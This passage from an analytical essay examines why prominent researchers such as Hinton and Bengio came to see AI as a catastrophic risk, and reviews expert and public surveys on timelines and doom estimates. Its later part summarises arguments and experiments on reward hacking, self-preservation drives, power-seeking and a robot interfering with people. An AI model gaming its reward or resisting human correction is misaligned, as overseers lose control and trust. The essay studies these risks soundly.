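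The public had seen the same ability when Google presented PaLM's explanations of jokes at its 2022 developer conference. Khan reports in *Google's AI Is Smart Enough to Understand Your Humor* that the announcement went largely unnoticed among the new phones and tablets. To find the result alarming, a person had to believe already that explaining jokes was the test. This is a problem for anyone who dates recognition of AI risk by famous milestones, because a private trial of a system that few people outside Google could use mattered a great deal to the most famous convert.

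Hinton's other reason was that computers can share what they learn. In a May 2023 talk, reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that many copies of a model can run on different machines and that whatever one learns, all the others then know, while a person who understands quantum mechanics needs a long time to teach it to anyone else. Bostrom had made much the same point in 1998, when he wrote that a new AI could take over an older one's skills by copying its connection weights. Hinton had certainly known for decades that networks can be copied, but his opinion of what they had learned changed. He had long thought computer models weaker than the brain, but now models with far fewer connections than a brain seemed to him to know a thousand times as much as any one person.

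He feared that such machines would try to gain control because control helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro had made the same argument about resources. By 2023 every step of the reasoning was at least 15 years old except the judgement that current methods were good enough.

Hinton's testimony goes against his interest, which makes it more credible, but he had less to lose by speaking out than a younger colleague would have. He was 75 and said that he left Google partly because of his age. He had once justified his research by quoting Oppenheimer. The Decoder reports that he no longer does so and that he wanted companies to stop scaling up their systems until they knew whether they could control them.

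Bengio gave the most detailed account of the five. His opposition softened fairly soon after the quarrel on the mailing list, and Krueger remembers him then thinking that the concern was valid and a few people should study it, but that other problems were more pressing. Bengio later evaluated Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He continued to believe that AI research was on a good course.

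He says he was comfortable with this because human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries" away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected such a distant machine to work quite differently from existing ones, and it seemed hard to design safety measures for something nobody could describe. McCarthy and Karnofsky had made similar points. If trained networks turn out to be good enough for human-level AI, though, researchers know what kind of machine to study and can start now. Progress in deep learning therefore answered two objections, that the danger was distant and that nobody could usefully prepare for it.

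When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found many. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then did noticeably better at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought neural networks lacked. The improvement probably came from more computing power and more or better data, without a fundamental change in design. He had also spent over two years developing a new training method that might close the remaining gap. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

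This was a large change. Bengio never said what chance he used to give to human-level AI within 20 years, but suppose it was 10 percent. Moving to 90 percent means moving from odds of 1:9 to 9:1, so the evidence would have to be 81 times as likely if human-level AI was that close as if it was not. For most people, a chatbot that made obvious mistakes would hardly be enough. But Bengio also had evidence that others lacked, his own unpublished idea of how to supply the missing part.

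He started reading more about AI safety only after revising his timeline, and he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He could have learned this in 2015 or 2019. Progress seems to have led him to look again at arguments he already had, but it did not prove them.

In a later interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that even a 1 percent chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable. By that standard he probably had reason to act in 2019, when he already thought the danger deserved some attention. Most of the change since then may therefore have been in how real the danger felt to him. He describes the change this way himself, and writes about his grandchild, who was 20 months old.

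These before-and-after comparisons are weaker than an experiment because other things also changed in early 2023. Thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton resigned and gave dozens of interviews. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that Bengio did not quite agree with him at that point. Some months later, Bengio credited a talk by Hinton with explaining why machines that reach the human level would soon pass it. Hinton, a friend of many years, therefore helped change Bengio's mind, although the language models had started the process.

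### The same progress and no alarm

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same language models and was not alarmed. Neither was Ng, who remains a public sceptic. Their reasons matter for the progress explanation because progress can answer only some objections. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* collected a number of objections in 2019 and replied to them. Russell chose the quotations in order to rebut them, so they may not show the sceptics at their best. The objections can be sorted by which of the five claims in the case for AI risk they deny.

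| Objection | Who made it | Claim it denies | Would more capable AI answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman robots are probably impossible | A 2016 report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford | Human-level AI is possible | Yes |
| Worrying now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Ng | It is near | Yes |
| AIs will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build it in | LeCun | It will pursue goals that people did not choose | Only if the systems start to behave that way |
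| A program clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm it was causing | Rodney Brooks, a roboticist | Its goals will be wrong | No |
| Advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with serious risks | Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist | People will fail to correct the error | No, and faster progress could weaken it |

If deep-learning progress made AI risk credible by making the danger seem closer, it should have persuaded people who had thought the danger too distant, but not people with other objections. Hinton and Bengio had thought it distant, and both changed their minds. LeCun, whose objection was about goals, did not. He has also argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, so he sees the timing differently too. The three prizewinners fit the explanation surprisingly well, as long as it isn't taken to mean that progress persuades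 everybody.

Ng does not fit so easily. His comparison with Mars is about how far off the danger is, and it now looks much closer. Russell replied with the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, making the same point as in his alien spaceship example, that a distant danger may need work now. He added that the comparison with Mars was false in any case, because nobody is trying to send billions of people there, whereas companies were spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. Both replies are good. Ng might say that a chatbot is still a long way from a machine that could endanger anyone. The disagreement would then be about how to interpret the milestone, as Yudkowsky predicted in his essay on fire alarms.

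Russell gave LeCun the same argument as Omohundro, that a machine needs no built-in survival instinct because self-preservation follows from almost any objective. Russell is right about a machine that plans ahead and can foresee its own shutdown. LeCun could answer that people may choose not to build that kind of machine, which was also Karnofsky's position in 2012. But Bengio noticed in 2023 that people could easily turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet, and he gave AutoGPT as an example. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions taking part in many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun" after going public with his concerns, but neither seems to have persuaded the other.

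Researchers' employers may explain part of the split. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, while Bengio was a professor and Hinton spoke out as he was leaving Google. But employment can't explain all of it, because Hinton was working for Google when he described himself to Bostrom as hopeless.

Some experts explained away a milestone when it was reached. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest things for a machine to do, and that the basic research would take at least 20 years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the system merely linked objects to words and did not understand what it saw, but then conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong. Unlike Hinton, who had kept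 his test for understanding and accepted the result, Poggio changed his test. This was not obviously unreasonable, because captioning may have been easier than he had thought.

Other researchers in the same profile of Bostrom objected that AI was too far off. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to create DENDRAL, thought it ridiculous to discuss the danger so early because AI was "eons away". In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out, Etzioni said that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, and then asked for evidence. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, had changed his mind about the science but did not sound alarmed. Twenty-five years earlier he thought there were gaping holes in the field's understanding, but by 2015 it was no longer obvious to him that any components were missing.

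Progress may even have made some researchers more inclined to deny that superhuman AI was possible, since nobody had needed to deny it while the field was failing. Russell was astonished that the 2016 AI100 report cast doubt on the possibility. He could not remember serious AI researchers ever having done so in public, and they were doing it during a period of extremely rapid advances. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an urge to defend AI against people who seemed to be attacking it.

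### Memory, publicity and friendship

Most of these accounts describe events from years before, and people tend to remember events as neater than they were. Krueger first wrote that Russell had begun speaking about the danger around the time of Bostrom's book or up to a year after it. He corrected this in a later post, because Russell had spoken on a conference panel in 2013. The error was small, but it made the book look like a cause of Russell's speaking out, which had begun before the book appeared.

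Journalists also introduce errors. On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio writes that he never said this, and that he had told the interviewer it was emotionally challenging to question work he had built his identity on. His long essay about his change of mind began as a correction.

People who change their minds also have more to say than people who don't. Suppose 100 researchers try ChatGPT and ten become worried. If nine of those ten and nine of the other 90 speak publicly about their views, half of the public statements come from researchers who became worried, although only a tenth of the researchers did. Any collection of testimony, including this one, therefore probably overstates how often progress changed minds.

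The five witnesses are not independent either. Hinton's course drew Krueger into the field, Krueger argued with Bengio for years, and Bengio thanks Krueger at the end of his essay. Russell's agreement with Bostrom helped convince Karnofsky. Krueger, who says he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, has a stake in how people tell the story. Still, Hinton's joke and Karnofsky's search for a counterargument are probably too specific to have been borrowed.

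Worry about AI sometimes falls while AI advances. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel described a shift among effective altruists over the previous three years, while AI continued to advance. Fewer of them expected sudden leaps in AI or very short timelines, and there was "less of a doom-y vibe". He doubted that new evidence could fully explain the shift. He also admitted to being "a bit fuzzy" about his own views three years earlier, which is a reason for caution when people confidently describe their opinions of a decade ago.

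The explanation can also be tested by whether a disappointing model made people less worried. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 after enormous publicity, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that many users thought it a step backwards in daily use, though it set records on benchmarks. The people most worried about AI were not reassured. This was defensible, because one clumsy launch is weak evidence of where the technology is going, and AI kept improving quickly afterwards. Still, nobody well known seems to have lengthened a timeline after a disappointing model by as much as Hinton shortened his when he gave up a forecast of 30 to 50 years after a model explained a joke.

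## Surveys: what AI researchers and the public believed, and when

Surveys include researchers who would not write essays about changing their minds. If deep-learning progress led researchers to recognize AI risk, surveys after 2012 should show them expecting human-level AI sooner and worrying about it more. They did come to expect it sooner, though mostly between 2022 and 2023, and many more came to want safety research. But the typical researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023.

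### Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers to find out what academics thought of the risks from AI. His questions, listed in *interview series on risks from ai*, included the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how likely human extinction would be if someone built a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe.

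AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* covers 37 interviewees, 20 of whom gave a full set of dates. Their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070, so the typical respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2035, about 25 years away. Yet most interviewees found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, a veteran of symbolic AI, answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin said 0.001 and Peter Gacs near 1 percent. But Michael Dyer thought it certain that people would lose their dominance, and that the robots would then decide whether to keep any people around.

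Before AlexNet, a group of experts expected human-level AI fairly soon and mostly saw no great danger in it. This counts against the idea that progress made AI risk credible simply by making human-level AI seem close. The interviews took place shortly after Watson's quiz victory and are the closest thing to a poll of researchers after it. Dyer called Watson impressive but complained that it fooled people into thinking computers understood language.

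Kruel had no fixed rule for choosing people. He wrote to famous researchers, people he found through web searches and people his readers suggested. AI Impacts classes 10 of the 27 interviewees with usable dates as researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI as broadly capable as a person. People who choose that field probably think the goal is within reach. Kruel also changed the question partway through, adding "within 100 years" after Kevin Korb pointed out that humanity is certain to go extinct eventually.

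Shane Legg's forecast is a reason to be cautious about attributing short timelines to deep learning. Legg, of DeepMind, told Kruel he saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. According to TIME, he says he first made that forecast more than two decades ago, long before DeepMind's Atari player or AlphaGo.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a more systematic survey, sent out between November 2012 and May 2013, weeks to months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought such a machine had a 50 percent chance of existing. Then, assuming it would eventually exist, they divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes for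 humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Answered | Median year for even odds | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on general AI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
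| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The groups differed much more about danger than about dates. The philosophers and the AGI enthusiasts saw two to four times as much risk as the two technical groups, though the philosophers expected high-level machine intelligence at about the same time as the technical groups did. The overall figure of 18 percent depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 42 percent of the answers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted three of the conferences, and their invitation said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence.

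Some sceptics chose not to answer the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 of the others who had not replied to find out their views, but only three responded.

AlexNet had made little visible impression by then. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to such a machine, 40 percent of respondents chose artificial neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science (48 percent), integrated cognitive architectures (42 percent) or algorithms learned from neuroscience (42 percent). It is therefore reasonable to treat the survey as showing opinion before the deep-learning boom, at least among the technical groups.

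The results of earlier polls depended heavily on who was asked. Müller and Bostrom published votes from a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI's founding workshop at Dartmouth College. All of the workshop's living participants attended. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years and 41 percent said it would never happen. In 2009, 21 people polled at an AGI conference typically expected an AI capable of Nobel-quality research by 2045. Too little had happened in AI between the two polls to explain the difference.

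### Six level years and a jump

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues have since run the only large survey that repeats nearly the same questions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes its main question as much like Müller and Bostrom's, but with a refined definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives that definition as a machine doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which was doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The 2016 survey's date of 2061 is therefore not evidence that researchers had become more doubtful since 2013, and these surveys can't show whether timelines moved between those years.

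| Survey | Who answered | Year for even odds of human-level AI | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 experts, 20 with full dates | 2035 | Not comparable; most thought extinction implausible |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 170 people | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors only | 29 people | 2050 | 8% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 | 5% (median) |
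| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 AI researchers | 2060 | 2% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 | 5% (median), 14% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 5% (median), 9% (mean) |

From 2016 to 2022 the expected date moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060, although GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, impressed many people in the field. The event went from 45 years away to 38, but six of those seven years were the time that had passed. As a group, researchers apparently saw the deep-learning advances of those years as about what they had already allowed for.

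Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers from June to August 2022 and again in October 2023. Between the two surveys, the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between, which makes this the best survey evidence for the progress explanation. Two famous open letters about AI's dangers and a great deal of press coverage also appeared in that period, but a letter about danger is not an obvious reason to expect the technology 13 years sooner.

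The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three future years. In 2023 the first group gave human-level AI even odds of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. That gap is larger than the change in the combined forecast after ChatGPT's release. But Grace and colleagues used both forms of the question in both surveys, and even 34 years is shorter than the combined figure of 37 from 2022, so the shift is real.

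Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like nearly the same thing as every task. The answers were 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The date again moved much closer after ChatGPT, by 48 years, but it was still about 70 years later than the date for tasks. It is hard to believe that many respondents were reporting a forecast they had already worked out.

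Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date came forward by only one year on average. Of the 18 tasks already in the 2016 survey, researchers now expected 15 later than the 2016 respondents had, even though they expected human-level AI sooner. They probably had not added up milestones to reach a date for human-level AI, and the jump in 2023 probably reflected a general impression that AI was progressing quickly.

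The combined dates also depend on the method. Analysts have to fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A one-year difference, like the one between 2016 and 2022, is too small to mean anything, but a thirteen-year difference is large enough to matter.

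AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

### Why the risk estimate stood still

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then asked them to divide 100 percent among possible outcomes, much as Müller and Bostrom had. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

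The assumption in the question matters because a respondent who now expects the machine in 2047 instead of 2060 has no particular reason to expect it to behave worse. The earlier date raises only the risk from machines built by a given year, and not by much. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, and raises the chance of its arrival by 2047 from 40 to 50 percent. The chance that such a machine exists by then and will lead to disaster rises from 2 to 2.5 percent, which is too small an increase to explain anyone's resignation from Google.

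The steady 5 percent suggests that researchers learned little from the progress they saw about whether advanced AI would have dangerous goals or whether people would correct those goals. It is not evidence that they ignored the progress.

The mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent. Both fell in the year of ChatGPT, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction, when one would expect a rise if progress made AI risk credible. Part of the fall may come from who answered. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 participants reached and answered this question, against 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If people with strong fears were more willing to finish the earlier survey, its mean would be too high. Grace and colleagues added four publication venues in 2023, but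 found that respondents from the two original conferences held very similar views to the rest, so the wider sample is probably not the reason.

The most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 gave a mean probability of 8 percent to an existential catastrophe, and the much larger group surveyed in 2023 gave 9 percent. The comparison is weak evidence, because one person changing their answer from 0 to 100 percent would have moved the 2013 mean by more than three points. Still, it gives no sign that ten years of deep learning made technical researchers more afraid of such a catastrophe.

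Their belief in something like Good's intelligence explosion has been just as stable. In 2013 the most-cited authors typically gave a 5 percent chance that machines far better than people would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 50 percent chance within 30 years. The medians for a similar question were 10 and 50 percent in 2016, and 10 and 60 percent in 2023.

The share of respondents who thought society should give safety research more priority than it was getting rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Nearly all of this rise came by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, while expected timelines for advanced AI barely changed, rather than in the following year, when they suddenly shortened. Between 2016 and 2022, the median chance respondents gave to an extremely good outcome also fell from 20 to 10 percent.

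Progress could also have caused this by putting imperfect systems into people's hands. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's potential risks, so a person who worries only about fake videos could support more of it. In 2023, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, the highest figure for any of the eleven scenarios. Systems trained on the wrong goals ranked much lower. Papers like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had also helped make AI safety more respectable by 2022, and the surveys cannot separate the two causes.

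Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent said this was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent said it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. They rated it more important, more urgent and harder than researchers had in 2016, so opinion had moved towards one of the older arguments.

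Respondents found the argument about seeking power less convincing. In 2023 they judged eleven traits that some of the best AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer fell below an even chance. Among those who answered another question in 2023, 55 percent thought that other people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, down from 59 percent in 2022.

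### The same question, very different numbers

People often give a different estimate of the chance of human extinction when the question is asked another way. This is a reason to be cautious about the alarming 5 percent figure that campaigners often quote.

The most extreme case comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). Participants who gave the odds of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5 percent. Others saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike and gave the odds as one in some number. Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The participants were college graduates, not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues think researchers' training with numbers may protect them somewhat, and they point out that respondents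 who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. That is slightly reassuring, though people who already worry about a danger are also likely to think about it more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it started, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI researchers' survey was about 50 percent. The researchers' median had been 5 percent and their mean 16 percent. Most of this tenfold difference in medians is probably because the audience had chosen to spend time on the subject, so it is weak evidence that concern rose over time. The question also had an extra phrase, respondents picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

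Other expert surveys vary across the same wide range, as Grace and colleagues show. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a forecasting tournament the same year, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, gave 0.38 percent. The questions cover different disasters and deadlines, so these figures can't be used to show a trend.

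Only about 17 percent of those contacted took the 2022 survey, and 15 percent took the 2023 one. Grace and colleagues paid participants and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions. They found no bias large enough to change the results much. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is decent evidence that they were not mainly activists.

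The safest comparison is between answers from the same people. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public, to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The ten-point scale put credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered the same question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

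Nine months of rapid progress therefore moved expectations slightly in the direction the progress explanation predicts. About 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their old answer, 15 percent rose by more than a point and 11 percent fell by more than a point. Participants had reason to be surprised by the pace of progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the AI evaluator METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

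The panel's experts thought AGI was 80 percent likely to arrive this century and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The 2023 forecast was 2047, but the difference almost certainly doesn't mean that experts now expect AGI later. The institute asked for the year in which most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and its definition requires a commercial system that beats the top tenth of professionals at almost all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. AI researchers and economists may also differ about what AI will soon do.

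### What researchers know of the old arguments

Surveys can also test whether concerned researchers got their concern from the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements.

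Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it.) Among academics, 70 percent had little or no familiarity with it. Far more respondents, 47 percent, said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

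| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average, 1 to 5) | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
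| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and that a badly behaved system could always be switched off, and they wanted AGI soon. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution. They also knew more of the safety literature and slightly less about practical machine learning. The split is close to Karnofsky's old distinction between tools and agents, and LeCun and Russell disagree along much the same line.

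At least 14 percent of the respondents must have agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge while knowing little or nothing about instrumental convergence, because the two shares, 51 and 63 percent, add up to 114. Some of them may know the idea from films without knowing the specialist term. Others may have worked it out for themselves, since Omohundro's version takes only a sentence or two to state. But a researcher can clearly accept the conclusion without having studied the argument.

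The reverse is also common. Many of the unconcerned had not rejected the case after examining it, which fits what Karnofsky heard in San Francisco in 2013 and Krueger in Montreal. By the same arithmetic, at least 20 percent agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. These views are compatible, so a majority for "concern" is weak evidence of how large a danger people have in mind.

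Field suspects that scepticism comes more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting it, but his data support this only modestly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. People who already worry are also more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. When Field had participants read a short passage, their views hardly changed, whether the passage came from Russell, from Bill Joy's essay, from a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or from an ordinary news story that did not mention AGI. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of a book's effect, but if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, one would expect Russell's passage to have changed people's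 views more than the news story did.

About 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and only 87 of the 111 participants reached the last third of the survey. The shares he gives for each profession are consistent with a total of 86 people, including 8 safety researchers. Most of those 8 came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. The striking averages for safety researchers therefore rest on seven or eight people who may well have known one another.

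Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a related conclusion from the history of the debate rather than a survey. They divide experts into "transformationalists", who take for granted that AI will remake society, and sceptics. They argue that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how technological change works, for example whether a trend in computing power will continue. They also report Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists differ in mood more than in technical judgement, and that he himself is "mildly depressed". This seems to conflict with his account of the joke and the shared weights, but both could be true. An optimist and a pessimist can agree that a language model is far better than they expected and still disagree about what will follow.

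If Fisher and Severini are right, more progress will not settle the argument by itself, and Field's table gives their view some support. About two years after ChatGPT's release, 42 percent of his respondents still agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27 percent thought existing methods could produce it. Field used a demanding definition of AGI, as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. But his respondents worked with deep learning every day, and most of them did not see it as an early form of the machine that the older arguments described.

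### The public

The public polls of 2023 were mostly about dangers nearer than extinction. Grace and colleagues cite a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 American voters, in which about 80 percent saw AI-generated misinformation as an important concern. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, the most common worry was misleading fake video and audio, which concerned 85 percent. Gallup found that three in four Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Chatbots and image generators had shown people how these harms might happen, whereas the case for extinction still rested on argument. Grace and colleagues suggest that the polls on jobs differed partly because some questions described mild job losses and others mass unemployment.

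In the Harris poll, the third of voters who said they had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who had not, which conflicts with the idea that seeing progress firsthand makes people worry. Perhaps trying it reassured them, or perhaps people who already liked the idea were the ones who tried it. AI researchers, who knew AI far better than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had never used it.

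The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel shows a similar mismatch between expecting progress and fearing it. The public expected AI to advance much more slowly than experts and superforecasters did. Its median date for a system that can reliably complete an eight-hour software task was 2037, against 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Yet only 42 percent of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. The public was also much less sure that AI would help people solve problems or make difficult decisions.

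Of the three groups, the superforecasters expected the most progress in AI but worried about it least, while the public expected the least progress and worried most. People can dislike AI because of jobs, fake videos, lonely children or distrust of the companies that make it, without believing that it will ever be very capable. A poll in which most people say they worry about AI is therefore poor evidence that the public accepts the risk of machines escaping human control, unless the pollster asked about that risk.

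## Experiments: whether the old arguments hold for trained networks

Most of the early arguments for AI risk did not explain how a machine would come to have goals. From about 2016, researchers began to rewrite the arguments for trained networks, and then to test them. Whether deep learning gave people a good reason to become worried depends on whether the arguments hold for such networks. So far, experiments have clearly shown that training can reward the wrong behaviour, and that a trained system can competently pursue the wrong goal. The evidence that trained systems try to preserve themselves is much weaker, and the behaviour often disappears when the instructions are clearer.

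### Restating the case for systems that learn

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. Earlier writers had described versions of two of them.

| Problem | How the robot could go wrong | Nearest older example |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner by maximising output |
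| Reward hacking | It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess | Omohundro's chess robot, which increases its win counter instead of playing |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask people about every object, so it throws out a lost phone with the sweet wrappers | None close |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | None close |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | None close |

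Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to matter more as reinforcement learning improved, agents and their environments became more complex, and people gave AI systems more direct control. They suggested that few people had studied reward hacking because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to do it dangerously. If so, progress in AI made the problem both more urgent and possible to study.

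They also showed how a safety measure could give a robot a reason to interfere with people. A designer who doesn't want the robot to break vases might penalise it for every change in its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing things.

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, went further that November in an essay called "Prosaic AI Alignment". He asked what would happen if people reached human-level AI without any new idea about how intelligence works, by running known methods such as reinforcement learning with far more computing power, and he put the chance of this at more than 10 percent. His example was an automated company trained to maximise profit. While the company was weak, its shareholders and the law could restrain it, and everyone might benefit. If it became stronger than both, nobody would know how to train it to serve its owners' wishes,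 because reinforcement learning needs a signal that a computer can easily calculate.

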